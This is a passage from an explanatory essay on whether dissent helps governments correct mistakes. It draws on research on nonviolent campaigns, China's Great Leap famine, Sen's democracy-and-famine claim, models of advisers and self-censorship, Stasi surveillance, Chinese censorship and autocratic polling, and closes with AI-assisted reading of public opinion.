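| Succeeded | 51% | 26% |
| Partly succeeded | 16% | 12% |
| Failed | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 only | under 34% | 8% |

These figures show whether a campaign removed a ruler or won a territory's independence, not whether the next government made fewer mistakes. Violent campaigns also do serious economic damage, and most of them fail. The economist Paul Collier estimated in 1999 that a seven-year civil war leaves average income about 15 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

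Later research has looked at whether democracy follows, which bears more directly on error correction. In *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, an interview with Nicholasen, Chenoweth said that countries with nonviolent campaigns were about ten times more likely to become democracies within five years than countries with violent ones, even when the campaign failed. Chenoweth explained that a failed nonviolent campaign can still strengthen moderates inside the government, and gave two examples. In Egypt, activists from a failed movement of the early 2000s helped to organise the uprising of 2011, and in Myanmar, the army crushed protests in 2007 but began reforms a few years later. Neither gain lasted, since the army took power in Egypt in 2013 and in Myanmar in 2021. The research also compares only two kinds of revolt, so it doesn't show how these countries would have done without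 one. And people may choose peaceful methods more often where democracy is already likely.

Researchers disagree about how firm the basic comparison is. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the eight main statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. He got the same estimates, but in three models the effect of nonviolence alone was not statistically significant. The book had marked it as significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were jointly significant.

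Dworschak worried more about campaigns missing from the data. A failed guerrilla war leaves bodies and news reports, while a peaceful movement that fizzles out may leave no trace. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found thirteen South American campaigns that the data had missed. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had missed some cases, but noted that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. Dworschak added invented failures to one of the fullest models, which covers 134 campaigns, and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

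This is less damaging than it sounds, because the result was only just significant to begin with, at the loose threshold of 10 per cent. The model also holds the number of participants constant. If peaceful campaigns win because more people dare to join them, this removes part of the effect the model is meant to measure. When Dworschak left the number of participants out of the model, the advantage of nonviolence grew and held up better when he added failures, although some unmeasured factor could still explain it. He concluded that the evidence was not robust, but did not claim that violence works as well. He considered the link between nonviolence and later democracy better documented.

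The dispute continued in 2026. In April, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book had misreported some results in ways that favoured its thesis, and that the data gave no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage. They added that this was not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August 2026 working paper with Stephan, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

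Success may also depend on who is protesting. Nonviolent movements drawn from dominant ethnic groups are roughly 20 per cent more likely to succeed than violent ones, but ethnic minorities gain no such advantage from nonviolence, according to research by Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts that Inkstick describes. When Borbáth and Dollbaum re-examined that study, the direction of the result held up better than its size. Using new data, Bivens and Thurber (2026) found in *Resistance is Not Futile* that excluded groups win less often than privileged ones, but still do better without violence than with it. Both findings are a problem for the idea that dissent corrects a government's errors, because the groups whose complaints a government is most likely to have overlooked also have the least power to make it listen.

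Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since the 1990s, when 65 per cent of them won. This decline is less disputed than its causes. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010, and organisers had come to rely on street marches, which they could now call quickly online. By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments had done. Rulers had purged unreliable officers, trained soldiers not to hesitate, and in some cases brought in foreign troops who had no family ties to the protesters. Movements in Bahrain and Brunei failed even though more than 3.5 per cent of the population took part, which Chenoweth had once thought almost guaranteed success. If these explanations are right, a ruler can now ignore protests that would have removed him thirty years ago,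 whether or not the protesters are right.

### False alarms and hired crowds

A government might try to be safe by giving way to every protest. In the earlier example, it would cancel 180 of the 300 bad policies and 140 of the 700 good ones. If cancelling a good policy does as much harm as cancelling a bad one does good, the net benefit is small, equal to that of cancelling 40 bad policies.

But people would notice that protest always works. Suppose they then protested against 90 per cent of bad policies and half of the good ones. The government would cancel 270 bad policies and 350 good ones, and do more harm than good. It would also have no basis for choosing between the two groups when the factory owners' workers marched the week after the villagers, since its rule would require it to raise the reservoir again.

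Britain's dispute over smallpox vaccination shows a better response to a partly false alarm. In the nineteenth century the law required parents to have their babies vaccinated and let magistrates repeatedly fine those who refused. In March 1885 tens of thousands of people marched against it in Leicester. Many of them wrongly believed that vaccination did not work. The government appointed a royal commission, which sat for seven years, confirmed that vaccination protected people, and recommended an end to the repeated fines, which fell hardest on the poor. An 1898 act let parents with a conscientious objection opt out. It took an inquiry to separate the marchers' fair complaint about the law from their mistake about the medicine.

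Some protests are staged or promoted under false identities. In 2017 and 2018, actors attended public meetings in New Orleans to support a new gas power plant. A contractor for the electricity company Entergy had arranged for them to be there, and many were paid about 60 dollars each. The city council approved the plant and later fined Entergy five million dollars. In May 2016, two groups of real protesters shouted at each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston, at rallies that Russian operatives had advertised through fake Facebook pages.

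Deceptions like these are dangerous because they imitate the effort that makes protest informative. But a government can deceive people much more easily by saying that a genuine crowd is fake, and the poll taken after the Gezi Park protests suggests that many people will believe it. Reporters exposed the New Orleans actors by finding and questioning some of them. Both lies are harder to sustain where the press is free to do that.

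### When dissent corrects more than it damages

No dataset records whether governments made better decisions after protests, so any list of the conditions under which dissent helps is based on individual cases and on partial measures such as the survival of democracy.

The best-supported condition is Dewey's, that people are better judges of where a policy hurts them than of how to fix it. The yellow vests knew what fuel cost them, and Leicester's parents knew what the fines did to poor families. Dissent does more good when officials treat it as a reason to investigate and can change part of a policy without abandoning all of it.

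It also helps if people who would lose from a concession have a way to object. A minister deciding on the gates could survey electricity customers as well as meet the villagers. Elections partly provide this, because they count people who didn't protest, though not foreigners or future generations.

Peaceful methods probably help. They risk fewer lives, and Wasow's findings suggest they are less likely to drive voters towards the other side. The claim that they succeed twice as often as violent ones is less reliable than its fame suggests, especially for minorities.

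When dissent removes a government, much depends on the months afterwards. Jonathan Pinckney, in *From Dissent to Democracy* (2020), found that democracy was more likely where people stayed active after the old ruler fell but stopped treating every dispute as all-or-nothing. Chenoweth and Cebul likewise argue that lasting gains depend on turning protest into influence over elections and institutions. That requires institutions that can survive a change of rulers, so that removing a minister doesn't also remove the staff who know how to run essential systems.

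## What happens to a government's knowledge when it punishes dissent?

A ruler who punishes dissent may see fewer protests, but he also gives people a reason to keep things from him. After protests in another city, Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania for twenty-four years, held a rally in Bucharest on 21 December 1989 to show that the country supported him. Television showed him stop, apparently baffled, when the crowd began to boo a few minutes into his speech, and soldiers shot him and his wife four days later.

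### Why a feared ruler is badly informed

The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained this kind of ignorance in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of a book he published in 1998. People who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him. The more he threatens them, the less he knows what they think of him, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Wintrobe's example was the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and could win every musical contest he entered without finding out whether he played well.

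Rewarding supporters does not solve the problem. Wintrobe (2001) argued that an insecure dictator cannot stay in power through repression alone, so he also has to win support, for instance with jobs and favours. But people who want favours have as much reason to praise him as people who fear him, and both may be hiding their real views, which Kuran called preference falsification.

Wintrobe was mainly concerned with whether a ruler knows how popular he is. Fear can also keep people from reporting other facts, such as a bad harvest, if reporting them sounds like criticism of the policy behind them.

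### The Great Leap Forward

In the Hundred Flowers campaign of 1956 and 1957, Mao Zedong invited educated Chinese people to criticise the Communist Party. When the criticism went further than he wanted, the party labelled about half a million people "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a plan to industrialise China within a few years. The party merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of peasants from the fields to steelmaking and construction.

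Local officials had just seen what happened to critics, and they competed to report enormous harvests. The government announced that China had grown 375 million tonnes of grain in 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. According to Sen's 1998 article *Insurance Against Famine*, the authorities still believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did as the famine approached its peak. Thinking grain was plentiful, they planted less of it, exported some and let the communal kitchens serve large meals.

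The state collected its share of the grain after the autumn harvest. It had banned private grain stores, so when a commune delivered too little, officials searched homes for hidden grain. A peasant who said there was none contradicted the reported harvest. Most people could not leave. In Xinyang, one of the worst-hit areas, post offices held back some 12,000 letters asking for help, according to the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng.

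The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had visited the countryside and doubted the reports. In July 1959, at a party conference in Lushan, he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Great Leap's achievements but criticised the exaggeration and waste. Mao had the letter circulated and denounced it. Peng lost his post, and the party began a campaign against "right opportunists", punishing officials across the country. Anyone who reported a poor harvest that autumn risked being taken for one of Peng's supporters.

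The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda collected official figures for these years. The percentages in the table are changes from the year before.

| | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest | +2.5% | −15.0% | −15.6% | +2.8% |
| Grain left in the countryside | −1.8% | −22.6% | −8.0% | +8.1% |
| Grain for the cities | +23.2% | +14.0% | −35.0% | −16.5% |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 12.0 | 14.6 | 25.4 | 14.2 |

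In 1959 the harvest shrank by 15 per cent, yet the cities received more grain than before. Villages ran out in the first months of 1960, and more people died that spring than at any other time in the famine. The government began a systematic response only in the summer. In 1961 it started importing large amounts of grain and released its reserves of 30 million tonnes. *Great Leap famine, 1958-62 (Urban Perspective)* reports that the usual city ration was about 15 kilograms a month. At that ration, the reserves would have fed more than 160 million people for a year.

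Estimates of the death toll run from about 15 million to 45 million. Ó Gráda (2007) explains in *The Ripple that Drowns?* that the official registers imply roughly 15 million deaths but missed many, both before and during the famine. Researchers who try to correct for this get higher figures, but their corrections involve a good deal of guesswork. He considers 25 million as plausible as 15 million. On either figure, no other known famine has killed as many people.

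### How much of the famine did false reports cause?

China's leaders later blamed local officials for exaggerating the harvests. The officials had exaggerated, but this explanation conveniently presented the leaders as victims of lies that their own punishments had encouraged.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, put more of the blame on the procurement system. They calculated that the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give each person about 2,300 calories a day. They estimated that an average of about 800 would have prevented mass deaths, given that children and old people need less. So the villages as a whole had enough food, but some places had far too little. They also found that provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine, which was not true in other years.

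Their explanation is that the planners fixed each region's deliveries in advance. The planners tried to take all the grain villagers didn't need for food and seed, so they took a larger share from productive regions. But the state often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so it based its targets on harvests from two or more years earlier and could not easily change them when crops failed.

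Suppose planners want to leave 200 kilograms of grain per person in each of two counties with equal populations, and people start to die below 150. The planners expect the fertile county to grow 400 kilograms per person, so they order it to deliver 200. They expect the poor county to grow 220 and order it to deliver 20. Both harvests then fall 15 per cent short. The fertile county grows 340 kilograms and is left with 140, so people die there. The poor county grows 187 and keeps 167, so its people go hungry but survive. The two counties keep an average of 153.5 kilograms per person, which would have kept everyone alive if shared equally.

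Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Honest statistics would also have arrived too late, so the mechanism does not require anyone to lie. But it depends on the villagers having no other way to be heard. They could see in November that their grain would not last until spring, and a complaint could have reached Beijing within days.

The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen attributed about 16 per cent of the famine deaths to the political radicalism of provincial leaders. They also found that provinces with larger purges in 1957 handed over more grain during the famine. This is some of the most direct evidence that punishing critics made the disaster worse. However, Meng and colleagues found that measures of political zeal, including those purges, explained little about where people died after accounting for grain production.

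Better information might not have prevented some of the harm, because a government that puts city dwellers first can know exactly how much grain there is and still let villagers starve. In *Food Availability, Entitlements and the Chinese Famine of 1959-61*, Lin and Yang (2000) found that both the fall in food supplies and the state's preference for feeding the cities significantly increased the death rate.

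Weather and poverty also contributed. Ó Gráda cites one weather index that accounts for 72 per cent of the shortfall in crop yields in 1960. He also found that poorer provinces lost a larger share of their people. This need not contradict the finding that productive provinces did worse, because the two studies measured different things. Ó Gráda used income per person, and a province could grow a lot of grain and still be poor.

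Nobody has worked out what share of the deaths false reports caused, and the estimates above overlap too much to be added together. False reports probably did the most damage in the first year, when the leaders believed they had a surplus. They explain less of what came later. In August 1959 the government cut its figure for the previous year's harvest by a third, to 250 million tonnes, which was still too high. The leaders therefore knew that officials had been exaggerating on a huge scale, and they had read Peng's letter, yet that autumn they took a larger share of the harvest than the year before. By then nobody could make them act on a warning, which was as much a problem as the lack of warnings.

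### Sen's claim about democracy and famine

The economist Amartya Sen concluded from cases like this that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent country that holds regular elections, has opposition parties and lets newspapers question the government. Newspapers tell a government about hunger, and elections make it dangerous to ignore their reports, so Sen's argument covers dissent as both information and pressure. He thought it hard to imagine a government that faced elections and a free press continuing the Great Leap for three years after it had failed.

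Mao came close to agreeing that a government loses information when it punishes dissent. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes him as saying after the famine, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". He used "democracy" to mean discussion under the party's leadership, and he did not propose letting anyone vote the party out.

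The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested part of Sen's argument in 2002, using data on sixteen Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When harvests fell or floods damaged crops, state governments distributed more food and spent more on relief where more people read newspapers. This effect came from newspapers in local languages rather than those in English or Hindi, perhaps because local papers reported more on local shortages. Governments also responded more where elections were more competitive. But all the states were part of one democracy, so the study cannot show what would have happened without elections or a free press.

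Sen's critics have mostly looked for famines in democracies, and the most disputed case is the Indian state of Bihar. After a severe drought in 1966, the government declared a famine there in April 1967 and organised relief that many writers have called a success. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites a survey in which average food intake in several parts of the state fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200, though another survey found a less extreme shortage. An official report put the death rate in 1967 at 13.9 per thousand, against about 10 in a normal year. In a state of roughly fifty million people, that would mean almost 200,000 extra deaths. The economist Jean Drèze, Sen's co-author on several books, also thought there was little evidence for the self-congratulation over Bihar.

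Whether Bihar refutes Sen depends partly on what counts as a famine, and Myhrvold-Hanssen complains that Sen never properly defined the word. The relief effort may have prevented a much larger disaster, but people still died of hunger.

Other elected governments have handled food crises badly. Malawi sold off its grain reserve shortly before a food crisis in 2002, and in 2005 Niger's president publicly dismissed reports of famine there. Ó Gráda describes the number of extra deaths in both crises as tiny, so the crises contradict Sen's claim only if famine is defined broadly. Sudan is a more serious counterexample. It had competitive elections and a free press when a severe famine struck the south in 1986–89, during a civil war. Southerners had too few seats in the national assembly, and the newspapers largely ignored them.

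Sen's claim is therefore too strong. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that elections and a free press make a government much less likely to let millions of its people starve, provided that those people can vote and reporters write about them. Even this claim depends heavily on comparing China with India, which differed in many other ways. A free press may also help less with chronic hunger, which seldom makes news. Sen himself pointed out that life expectancy had risen much more in China than in India before 1979.

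### Why a ruler may prefer bad advice

Peng was a minister with direct access to Mao, and most modern dictators have ministries and experts to advise them, yet they still make mistakes those experts could have prevented. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a rational ruler chooses incompetent advisers because he cannot trust competent ones.

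In each round of the model, a ruler may be in danger of losing power. He can play safe, which requires a sacrifice, or take a risk, which requires none. He falls only if he is in danger and takes the risk. Since he cannot tell whether he is in danger, he hires an adviser whose competence, *θ*, is the probability that the adviser reads the situation correctly. It ranges from one half (a coin toss) to one.

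The adviser may have an interest in lying. Suppose he sees danger but tells the ruler that all is well. If the danger is real, the ruler falls and the new ruler gives the adviser a reward, *R*. If the adviser has misread the situation, the ruler survives and imposes a punishment, *π*. An honest adviser simply gets his wage, *w*. If *q* is the probability that the ruler is in danger in any given round, the adviser lies when

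*R* > *w* + (*w* + *π*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*).

Suppose that *q* is 0.3, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time and sees danger can be 79 per cent sure that it is real, so he will lie for any reward above 2.3. An adviser who is right only 60 per cent of the time can be 39 per cent sure, so he will lie only for a reward above 8.8. The less accurate adviser is more loyal because he is less sure that he can betray the ruler safely.

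A ruler who expects to retire peacefully if he loses power can risk appointing an expert adviser. If he expects his successor to execute him, loyalty matters more to him, so he accepts a worse adviser and makes more mistakes.

Repression makes losing power more dangerous. The winner of each power struggle decides whether to kill the loser. Killing him makes a challenge in the next round less likely, but it also gives the winner a reputation as a killer. If he later loses, the new ruler will probably kill him to stop him from returning to power and killing again. Once he has this reputation, he has little reason to spare anyone else, so he goes on killing his rivals and relying on poor advice.

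Countries can also settle into a milder pattern, in which winners spare losers because they expect the same treatment if they later lose. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once. In the model, this pattern is possible only under some conditions, while the violent one is always possible. Within the violent pattern, rulers choose even worse advisers when repression prevents challenges more effectively, probably because a ruler who faces fewer rivals has more to lose if he falls.

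The model is about killing rivals for power, which is narrower than punishing dissent. It applies to critics and protesters only to the extent that jailing them also makes a ruler more afraid of losing office.

### How well the model fits the invasion of Ukraine

Vladimir Putin's rule fits much of this pattern. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, Egorov considers him a perfect illustration of a leader who began relatively competent and then declined. Putin came to rely more on old acquaintances and less on professional officials, and he gave senior posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. In the year before the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the state jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and outlawed his organisation. Egorov and Sonin write that before the invasion, Putin ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported the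 war.

Egorov and Sonin also admit that the evidence about how Putin decided to invade is anecdotal, and that their model is not a theory of why wars happen. They first circulated the paper in April 2023, after the invasion, so they were explaining it rather than predicting it. In the model, an expert adviser is dangerous because he might deliberately deceive the ruler. Egorov and Sonin think Putin's inner circle failed to warn him, but nobody has shown that his advisers were trying to bring him down.

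Putin also kept competent people in some important posts. Elvira Nabiullina, a respected economist, ran the central bank before and after the invasion and helped the economy survive sanctions. This suggests that rulers may accept experts in jobs from which it would be hard to stage a coup. A model with one adviser leaves out this possibility.

Fear of the ruler may not have been the only source of error. Many Western officials, who had no reason to flatter Putin, also expected the Russian army to take Kyiv within days. Democracies can make similar mistakes, as Egorov and Sonin acknowledge: the United States badly underestimated the costs of invading Iraq in 2003. The model gives a plausible reason why nobody stopped Putin, but it cannot show that better advisers would have stopped him.

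### Who goes quiet under surveillance

Ordinary people also decide how much to say, and a government may never learn what they left out. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) model this choice in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*. Each person wants to express some level of dissent, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). The authority tolerates dissent up to a limit and punishes whatever it observes above that. It is more likely to notice stronger dissent. People also differ in boldness, which is how much they value speaking their minds compared with avoiding punishment.

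Suppose the limit on dissent is 0.2, and the chance that the authority notices someone is 0.4 plus 0.6 times the amount of dissent they express. Anyone caught above the limit gets the same punishment, worth −1, and each person has a boldness of 1.5. Someone who wants to speak at 0.5 would gain 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 over stopping at the limit, but her expected punishment is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so she holds back to 0.2. Someone who wants to speak at 0.9 would gain 1.05 and expect a punishment of 0.94, so he speaks at 0.9.

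In this example the authority hears from its angriest opponents, but everyone who wants to speak at a level between 0.2 and about 0.78 appears only mildly dissatisfied. Losing this group's honest views is harmful because in Lohmann's model a leader can learn about a policy only from moderates.

If the punishment grows with the offence, the pattern can reverse. Mild critics may say what they want, because the authority is less likely to notice them and will punish them only lightly. The angriest people tone down their criticism, so the authority hears complaints but underestimates how serious they are. A record of what people said in public, and an AI system trained on that record, would have the same gaps.

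Daymude and colleagues also show that an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, observing everything and threatening a severe enough punishment. If people believe the threat, nobody dissents and the authority never has to punish anyone.

Few governments could impose such a policy overnight, so the researchers simulated one that changes its rules a little at a time and keeps any change that leaves it better off. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first became more tolerant because punishing so many people was too great a burden. It then gradually reduced the amount of dissent it allowed while increasing surveillance and punishment. The most outspoken people who were not very bold toned down their dissent a little at first and then more, until almost nobody dissented. The researchers compare this sequence to the Hundred Flowers campaign and the crackdown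 that followed. But when they made the population bold enough, the authority usually ended up tolerating dissent.

The simulated authority acts only to reduce dissent and the burden of punishing it. It gains nothing from hearing complaints and suffers no failed harvest or lost war when it doesn't hear them. A real ruler who understood those risks might stop before silencing everyone. The people in the main simulations also do not influence one another, which leaves out the cascades that Kuran and Lohmann studied.

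The researchers use real cases to illustrate the model, not to test it. After newspapers revealed in June 2013 that an American intelligence agency was monitoring internet use, fewer people visited Wikipedia articles on topics they might want to keep private. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, Twitter users there deleted old posts and moved away from politically sensitive subjects. Both changes fit the model, but they would also fit many simpler accounts of fear.

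### The lasting effects of Stasi informers

People may stay wary after surveillance ends. By 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had more than 170,000 unofficial informers in a country of about sixteen million. Many reported on colleagues, neighbours or friends. The Stasi closed soon after the Berlin Wall fell, so researchers could study whether its informers still affected people's lives under a different government.

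*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, examines the lasting effects of Stasi informers in East Germany. Some of the Stasi's regional offices recruited more informers than others, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with local conditions. The economists compared neighbouring places on either side of the boundaries between these offices' territories, because such places were likely to be similar in other ways. Where there had been more informers, people trusted strangers and public institutions less after reunification. They also had lower incomes, were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to run their own businesses.

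The comparison is valid only if those offices did not differ in other ways that affected later incomes, and such differences are hard to rule out completely. It also shows only the effect of having more or fewer informers, because every part of East Germany had some. The study did not measure how willing people were to complain to officials. But someone who distrusts both her neighbours and public institutions has less reason to sign a petition or report a local problem, so a later democratic government may hear less from such people even if it punishes nobody.

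## Can a government learn the same things without allowing dissent?

The Stasi recruited informers because East Germany's leaders wanted to know what people thought without letting them say it in public. Other governments have hoped to learn this by gentler methods. They can poll people privately, count complaints, read letters and online posts, and track prices and harvests. If a government can learn from these sources what it would have learned from a march, it can correct its mistakes without burned buildings or deaths.

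There are good reasons to think other information can substitute for dissent. Protest is a crude measure, because people also march against good policies, and small groups with a lot at stake turn out in disproportionate numbers. The minister would learn more about whom the gates help and hurt from a good survey of the valley and the capital than from a crowd. Democracies, too, rely on polls and flood gauges. But these instruments may work less well where people are afraid to speak.

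### Tolerating small protests

A sociologist estimated that China had about 180,000 protests and other "mass incidents" in 2010 (cited in King, Pan and Roberts 2013, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*), yet the government did not seem close to falling. In *Regularizing Rioting*, Lorentzen (2013) used a formal model and evidence from China to explain why an autocrat might tolerate or even encourage small protests over economic grievances. Without competitive elections or a free press, an autocrat has trouble finding out which groups are dangerously discontented and what his local officials are doing. He can learn both from small protests. The model predicts that they will be most common where discontent is neither very high nor very low.

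A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a government might allow protest. Some of a country's 100 villages will revolt unless the government helps them, but the government does not know which ones. It loses 4 units by helping a village and 10 if a village revolts. If it lets the villages protest, it loses 1 unit to disorder for each of the 100, but it learns which are desperate and can help only those.

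| Desperate villages | Cost of helping nobody | Cost of helping every village | Cost of allowing protest and helping those that protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 400 | 140 |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | 260 |
| 90 | 900 | 400 | 460 |

With 10 desperate villages, the government does best to help none and accept the risk, and with 90 it does best to help them all. Allowing protest is worthwhile only between these extremes, when the government is most uncertain about which villages need help. So if the number of desperate villages fell from 90 to 40, protests would appear where there had been none, even though people had become less angry. Lorentzen therefore warns against reading a rise in protest as a sign of rising discontent or a weak regime.

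The method works only if protest stays risky enough that contented villages do not march just to get the money. The government also learns mostly about complaints it is willing to hear, such as unpaid wages, and much less about grievances that would unite people across the country. And a tolerated protest is still dissent, so this government limits dissent but still relies on it to learn about problems.

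### Leaving criticism online and removing calls to assemble

Censors can be selective too. King and colleagues wrote programs that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and later checked which had disappeared. The programs could save posts before censors removed them because people did most of the censoring by hand, usually within a day. The researchers collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors had removed roughly 13 per cent of all posts.

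To find out what the censors were looking for, the researchers identified 87 sudden surges of posts, each set off by an event. They compared the share of posts removed during each surge with the share removed on the same topic at other times. When the event involved protests, or people who had organised them before, the share removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge than at other times. It was 1 point lower than at other times when the event was a government policy, and 4 points lower for other news. The censors gave no special attention to surges about rising food prices or a government increase in electricity prices.

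During events that might bring people together, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that criticised it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that the iodine in it protected them from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but censors removed many of the posts about it. King and colleagues concluded that the government tolerated criticism and was trying to stop people from organising. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, who tried to remove both.

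A government that censors in this way can still get much of the information in dissent. Officials can read that people are angry about electricity prices, and censors read even the posts they delete. But other citizens lose information they could have used. In Jiangsu province, people wrote that battery factories had poisoned children with lead and that hospitals would not release the test results. Censors removed many of the posts because villagers had gathered at a factory. Parents elsewhere who might have had their own children tested were then less likely to learn about the poisoning.

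The study could not count posts that people were too frightened to write, or that keyword filters had blocked. King and colleagues thought these were probably the posts that interested the government most. Other researchers dispute how tolerant the censors were. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky pointed out that the government had used public consultations to ask for some of the criticism it left online. *Dilemma of Criticism* describes a rival theory, in which the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

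Censors may also have become stricter since 2011. TechCrunch examined a leaked dataset apparently meant to train a language model to find sensitive posts. It held more than 133,000 labelled examples, on subjects including pollution, labour disputes and rural poverty, according to AI News' *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship*. A government trying to correct its mistakes would want to hear about these subjects.

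### Why a fall in complaints can be bad news

The political scientist Martin Dimitrov used party and police archives to study how communist governments learned about discontent, mainly in Bulgaria, East Germany and China. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) he distinguished information the state collects without people's consent, for instance through informers, from information people volunteer in complaints. Complaints can reveal discontent early, while people still expect the state to act on them. By the time an informer reports that someone is planning a protest, that person has often given up on asking the state for help.

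Communist governments therefore encouraged people to write in about leaking roofs, empty shops and rude officials. An East German law of 1975 gave offices four weeks to reply. Some petitioners threatened not to vote in the next election, which put pressure on local officials because they had to deliver nearly unanimous turnout.

The number of complaints depends on how many people have a grievance and on how many of them think it is worth writing. Suppose 10,000 households have leaking roofs and 30 per cent of them write to the housing ministry, which receives 3,000 letters. A year later 12,000 roofs leak, but only 15 per cent of the households still believe that anyone will help, and only they write. The ministry receives 1,800 letters and can report the 40 per cent fall as a success.

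In Bulgaria, complaints fell in the years before the regime collapsed in 1989, which Dimitrov interpreted as a loss of trust. In China, the official count of petitions also declined after the mid-2000s, while protests kept increasing. Neither case proves that lost trust was the cause, since a government can also receive fewer complaints because it has dealt with them or made complaining harder. A government would need evidence other than the complaints to tell which explanation is right.

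Reading the letters is not always enough either. The historian Jonathan Zatlin has described how East Germans' petitions about cars grew angrier in the 1980s, as people waited ten years or more for a car. The government knew this well but could not produce enough cars.

Letters, like the complaints in the two Chinese experiments, help a ruler most when they are about his subordinates. A letter that criticises the central government's policy goes to the people who made that policy, and they can safely ignore the letter.

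### Private polls and public statistics

A government can ask people what they think instead of waiting for letters. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) points out that autocracies quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read. These governments want to know what the public thinks without letting citizens find out what other citizens think.

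People may lie to a pollster, but some survey methods make honesty safer. In a list experiment, researchers give each person several statements and ask only how many they agree with. Half the people get one extra, sensitive statement, such as "I support the Communist Party". If their average is 2.7 and the other group's is 2.1, about 60 per cent must have agreed with the extra statement, although nobody can tell who did. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China in a study published in 2024. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of people said they supported the party. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 per cent, and even that may be too high, because some people may not have trusted the method.

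A government could use the same technique and learn a good deal. But a poll covers only the questions officials think to ask. The planners who left tenants out of the compensation scheme would probably not have asked whether tenants deserved compensation, whereas a tenant could have raised the subject at a public meeting.

Economic statistics avoid the problem of frightened respondents, but publishing them can help citizens to organise. In the model that Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015), in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability*, developed, a citizen knows her own income but cannot tell whether a bad year was her own bad luck or the result of bad government. A protest can remove a bad ruler if enough people join. She joins if

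Pr(the ruler is bad) × *β* > *κ*,

where *β* is what she gains by taking part in a successful protest and *κ* is the cost of taking part.

Suppose that *β* is 10 and *κ* is 6, so she will protest only if she is more than 60 per cent sure that the ruler is bad. She starts at 50 per cent. If a poor income like hers is 1.25 times as likely under a bad ruler as under a good one, her own bad year makes her 56 per cent sure, and she stays at home. Then the government publishes figures showing a national slump, which is three times as likely under a bad ruler. She is now 79 per cent sure. She knows that everyone else can see the same figures, so she expects others to protest too.

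To test the model, Hollyer and colleagues measured how much economic data 125 countries reported to the World Bank from 1980 to 2010, using 240 statistical series. Autocracies that reported more had more strikes and protests, and mass revolts or transitions to democracy were more likely to remove their rulers. They did not have more assassinations or guerrilla wars, and they had fewer coups. In separate work, the same researchers found that more open democracies were more stable, which makes it less likely that openness is merely a sign of a weak state. The researchers stress, however, that these associations do not prove that publishing data causes protest.

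If an autocrat collects figures but keeps them secret, nobody outside the government can point out when they are wrong, as many Chinese villagers could have done with the harvest figures of 1958.

### What censorship does to an AI that reads opinion

No ministry could employ enough people to read everything a country's citizens write, but a computer program can get through most of it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that this might turn dictatorships' attempt to gather all information in one place from an old weakness into an advantage. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers behind the censorship study, says in Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that a government using AI also need not rely as much on human agents, who may have their own reasons to mislead it. A program has no career to protect, unlike the district officer who reported that the wet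 season had passed without incident. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) adds that surveillance data can be used to improve the surveillance itself.

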